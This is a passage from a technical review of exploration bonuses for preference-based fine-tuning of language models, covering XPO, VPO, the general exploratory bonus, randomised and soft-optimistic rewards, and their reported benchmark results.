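XPO's guarantee assumes that the learner can minimise its loss exactly. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, even for policies with linear rewards, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as the KL penalty weakens. A language model can also produce a vast number of rare responses. Lowering the probability of common responses doesn't guide the learner towards particular rare ones, unless the policy class already excludes most of them.

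### An objection from 2025

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that a bonus proportional to J\*(r) doesn't produce optimism at all. They make the DPO substitution r = (1/η) log(π/π_ref) in the closed form for the optimal value:

J\*(r) = (1/η) log E_ref[exp(ηr)] = (1/η) log E_ref[π/π_ref] = (1/η) log 1 = 0.

The bonus is zero for every policy, so the learner ends up with the same set of policies as with ordinary DPO.

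The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the choice of constant added to the reward. Replacing the reward with (1/η) log(π/π_ref) sets Z = 1 for every prompt, which gives every reward an optimal value of zero. VPO instead sets the average reward under π_cal to zero, so J\* can vary with the reward. In the example with 70 wins out of 100, J\* is 0.088 at a reward difference of 0.85 and 0.189 at 1.27. The lemma therefore applies to an uncalibrated bonus but not to VPO.

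Li and colleagues extend the objection to other divergences. When the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), for example, their version of the bonus is largest at π = π_ref, so it favours responses that the reference policy already prefers. This again results from the choice of constant. If the average reward under the reference policy is zero, then the reference policy has a value of zero under any such penalty. The optimal value is then at least zero, and it is positive whenever some policy improves on the reference. A calibrated bonus therefore favours rewards whose best policy differs from the reference.

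VPO's guarantee does not cover its implementation, which uses rejected responses in place of samples from π_cal. The theorem requires a fixed π_cal that does not depend on the algorithm, while rejected responses come from a policy that changes during training. Li and colleagues also criticise this substitution, but because the average reward of rejected responses is not zero. That criticism is weaker, since the zero-average condition restricts the rewards, not π_cal, and adding a constant to the rewards can always satisfy it.

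The objection doesn't apply to XPO either, because its bonus, the log-probability of reference responses, varies with the policy. Li and colleagues accept that the losses used in practice can work, and their framework includes both VPO and XPO as special cases.

### The general exploratory bonus

Li and colleagues call a bonus optimistic if it pushes a response's probability up more strongly, or down less strongly, the less often the learner has sampled that response. In practice they use the reference policy to represent past sampling. Under a KL penalty, their general exploratory bonus (GEB) is

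(1/η) E_ref[u(π(a | x))],

where u is a positive, decreasing function of the response's probability. The learner subtracts a multiple κ of this bonus from the DPO loss. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives XPO's term, and the new choices are 2 − π, 1/π and 1 + arctanh(1 − π). VPO meets the strict condition when π_cal equals π_ref. If π_cal is a separate fixed distribution, the relevant derivative is exactly zero.

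The functions behave differently when π is small. XPO's bonus lowers the log-probability of every reference sample with the same force. The force is instead proportional to π with u = 2 − π and to 1/π with u = 1/π, so the second function's force is strongest for responses that the policy almost never gives. For the earlier 100-token response with probability 8 × 10⁻³¹, the two forces differ by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. In one experiment, Li and colleagues set κ to 50 for the first function and 0.05 for the second, which suggests that their code rescales the probabilities of long responses.

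Like the earlier methods, GEB does not directly measure how many informative comparisons people have made. The likelihood counteracts the bonus where data exist, but a response can be common without being well understood.

### Acting on a random reward

In each round, the randomised exploration of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues works as follows:

1. It fits the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ to all the comparisons so far.
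2. It draws θ̃ from a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance βₙ²Σₙ⁻¹.
3. It uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for θ̃.
4. It asks for a comparison between a response from this policy and one from the previous round's policy.

A large enough share of the draws overestimates the best policy's value, and this gives the regret bound of order √(d³T/γ). In the example with directness and tables, the estimated weight for tables is 1.10, with a standard error of 1.15. Even if the draws used that standard error instead of the larger theoretical radius, about 17 per cent would give tables a negative weight. The learner would therefore try answers both with and without tables, and the draws would agree more as comparisons accumulated.

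The method is tractable if the features are fixed and the reinforcement learning step works. With a language model, each draw requires another training run. A typical experiment has three rounds, so it would use only three draws, and one unlucky draw could determine a third of the data.

### Averaging over uncertain rewards

The soft optimistic reward (1/η) log E[exp(ηr)] from *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* needs neither a search nor a random choice. If the distribution of possible rewards is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, the result is

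μ + ηs²/2.

This bonus depends on the variance, while an upper confidence bound depends on the standard deviation. At η = 10, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a bonus of 1.25, and one of 0.1 gives 0.05. A bonus of two standard deviations would be 1.0 and 0.2 in the same cases. Soft optimism therefore fades faster as the learner collects data, and it has no regret bound like those for KL-UCB.

A developer could estimate the distribution with an ensemble of reward models. Suppose five models score a response 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. At η = 10 the exact formula gives 0.66 and the Gaussian formula gives 0.75. At η = 100 they give 0.78 and 3.0, so the Gaussian approximation can far exceed every model's score. With five models, the relative error in the estimated variance is about 71 per cent. The exact formula never exceeds the highest score, so if all the models share a mistake, the learner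 has no reason to explore it.

Two reward models can agree on every preference comparison even if their rewards for all responses to a prompt differ by a constant, and this difference would look like uncertainty. Subtracting each model's average reward on the reference policy's responses to that prompt removes it.

*A Unifying Lens* reports no experiments. It recommends the pessimistic counterpart, μ − ηs²/2, to prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

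### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

An exploration bonus affects both the data the learner collects and the model it trains on those data, but only the first effect is exploration. A comparison with a baseline that learns from a fixed dataset also includes the benefit of new labels.

Xiong and colleagues could not calculate the enhancer's uncertainty set for a neural network, so they used variants of the main policy as the second policy, such as the same model at a different sampling temperature or a policy that takes the best of several samples. Best-of-eight sampling stays close to the main policy, with a KL divergence of at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, but it doesn't target uncertainty. Starting from Zephyr-SFT-7B, they reached a win rate of 34.79 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and outperformed strong baselines, including DPO. That comparison tests the whole procedure, including the fresh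 labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of optimism.

Mei and colleagues compared VPO with online DPO, which also receives fresh labels. In one experiment, a small PaLM 2 model summarised Reddit posts and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the summaries. VPO's win rate over the starting model fluctuated more during training than online DPO's but ended higher. The larger of two bonus weights did better against online DPO.

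They also trained Zephyr-7B on about 61,000 prompts, in one round of DPO and three of VPO, with a preference model as the judge. After the last round, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 22.15 per cent for VPO and 22.19 per cent for iterative DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, VPO scored 7.61 and iterative DPO 7.46. The DPO scores came from another paper's training runs, so small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

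The XPO experiment is better controlled. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using labels from a preference model. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0, so both methods received fresh data.

| | DPO, round 1 | XPO, round 1 | DPO, round 3 | XPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 23.3 | 22.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult chat prompts | 19.2 | 18.7 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
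| GSM8K, school mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

In the first round, both methods learn from the starting model's responses, so the bonus cannot yet have improved the data. XPO was slightly worse at that point and moved ahead later, as one would expect if its data were more informative. But Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can change the chat scores by 3 to 4 points, more than XPO's lead. Training ordinary DPO on the data XPO collected would show whether those data were better.

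Xie and colleagues also compared XPO with a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, which uses four times as many generated responses. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. XPO comes close to or exceeds these scores with less data, but DPO without a bonus also does this on Arena-Hard, so optimism does not account for all of the reduction in data.

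### The 2025 experiments

Li and colleagues ran three rounds of training with two starting models, using a reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts, under a KL penalty. SELM, another method from 2024, uses a bonus similar to XPO's.

| | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
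| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, range of three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

XPO and VPO beat DPO with the first model and lost to it with the second. All three versions of GEB beat DPO with both models, by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. XPO also beat DPO in the SE-POPO test described earlier. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GEB with the Llama model scored between 24.9 and 28.3, compared with 25.7 for DPO.

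Li and colleagues also found that, in the last round, models trained with GEB produced more responses with a low probability under the reference policy. Measures of word diversity hardly changed, however. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0 per cent for DPO and between 26.9 and 27.4 per cent for GEB. Performance was stable while the bonus was between a hundredth and a millionth of the main loss. It is hard to see how such a small term could redirect exploration unless its gradient is very large relative to its value.

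In these experiments, GEB applied the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. This pushes the probability of rejected responses down further, which could improve the final policy even if the data it collected were no more informative.

The largest gains came from mathematics problems that Li and colleagues selected to make exploration difficult. They started with 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000. A program checked the answers, and each training pair had one correct and one incorrect response. The scores are the share of test problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

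| | DPO | GEB, range of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

These results fit the theory, since a bonus should help most when the reference policy rarely gives the right answer. But a score based on 16 attempts can also rise because a model varies its answers more, whether or not it learned from better data. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, the largest gain is about two more problems solved.
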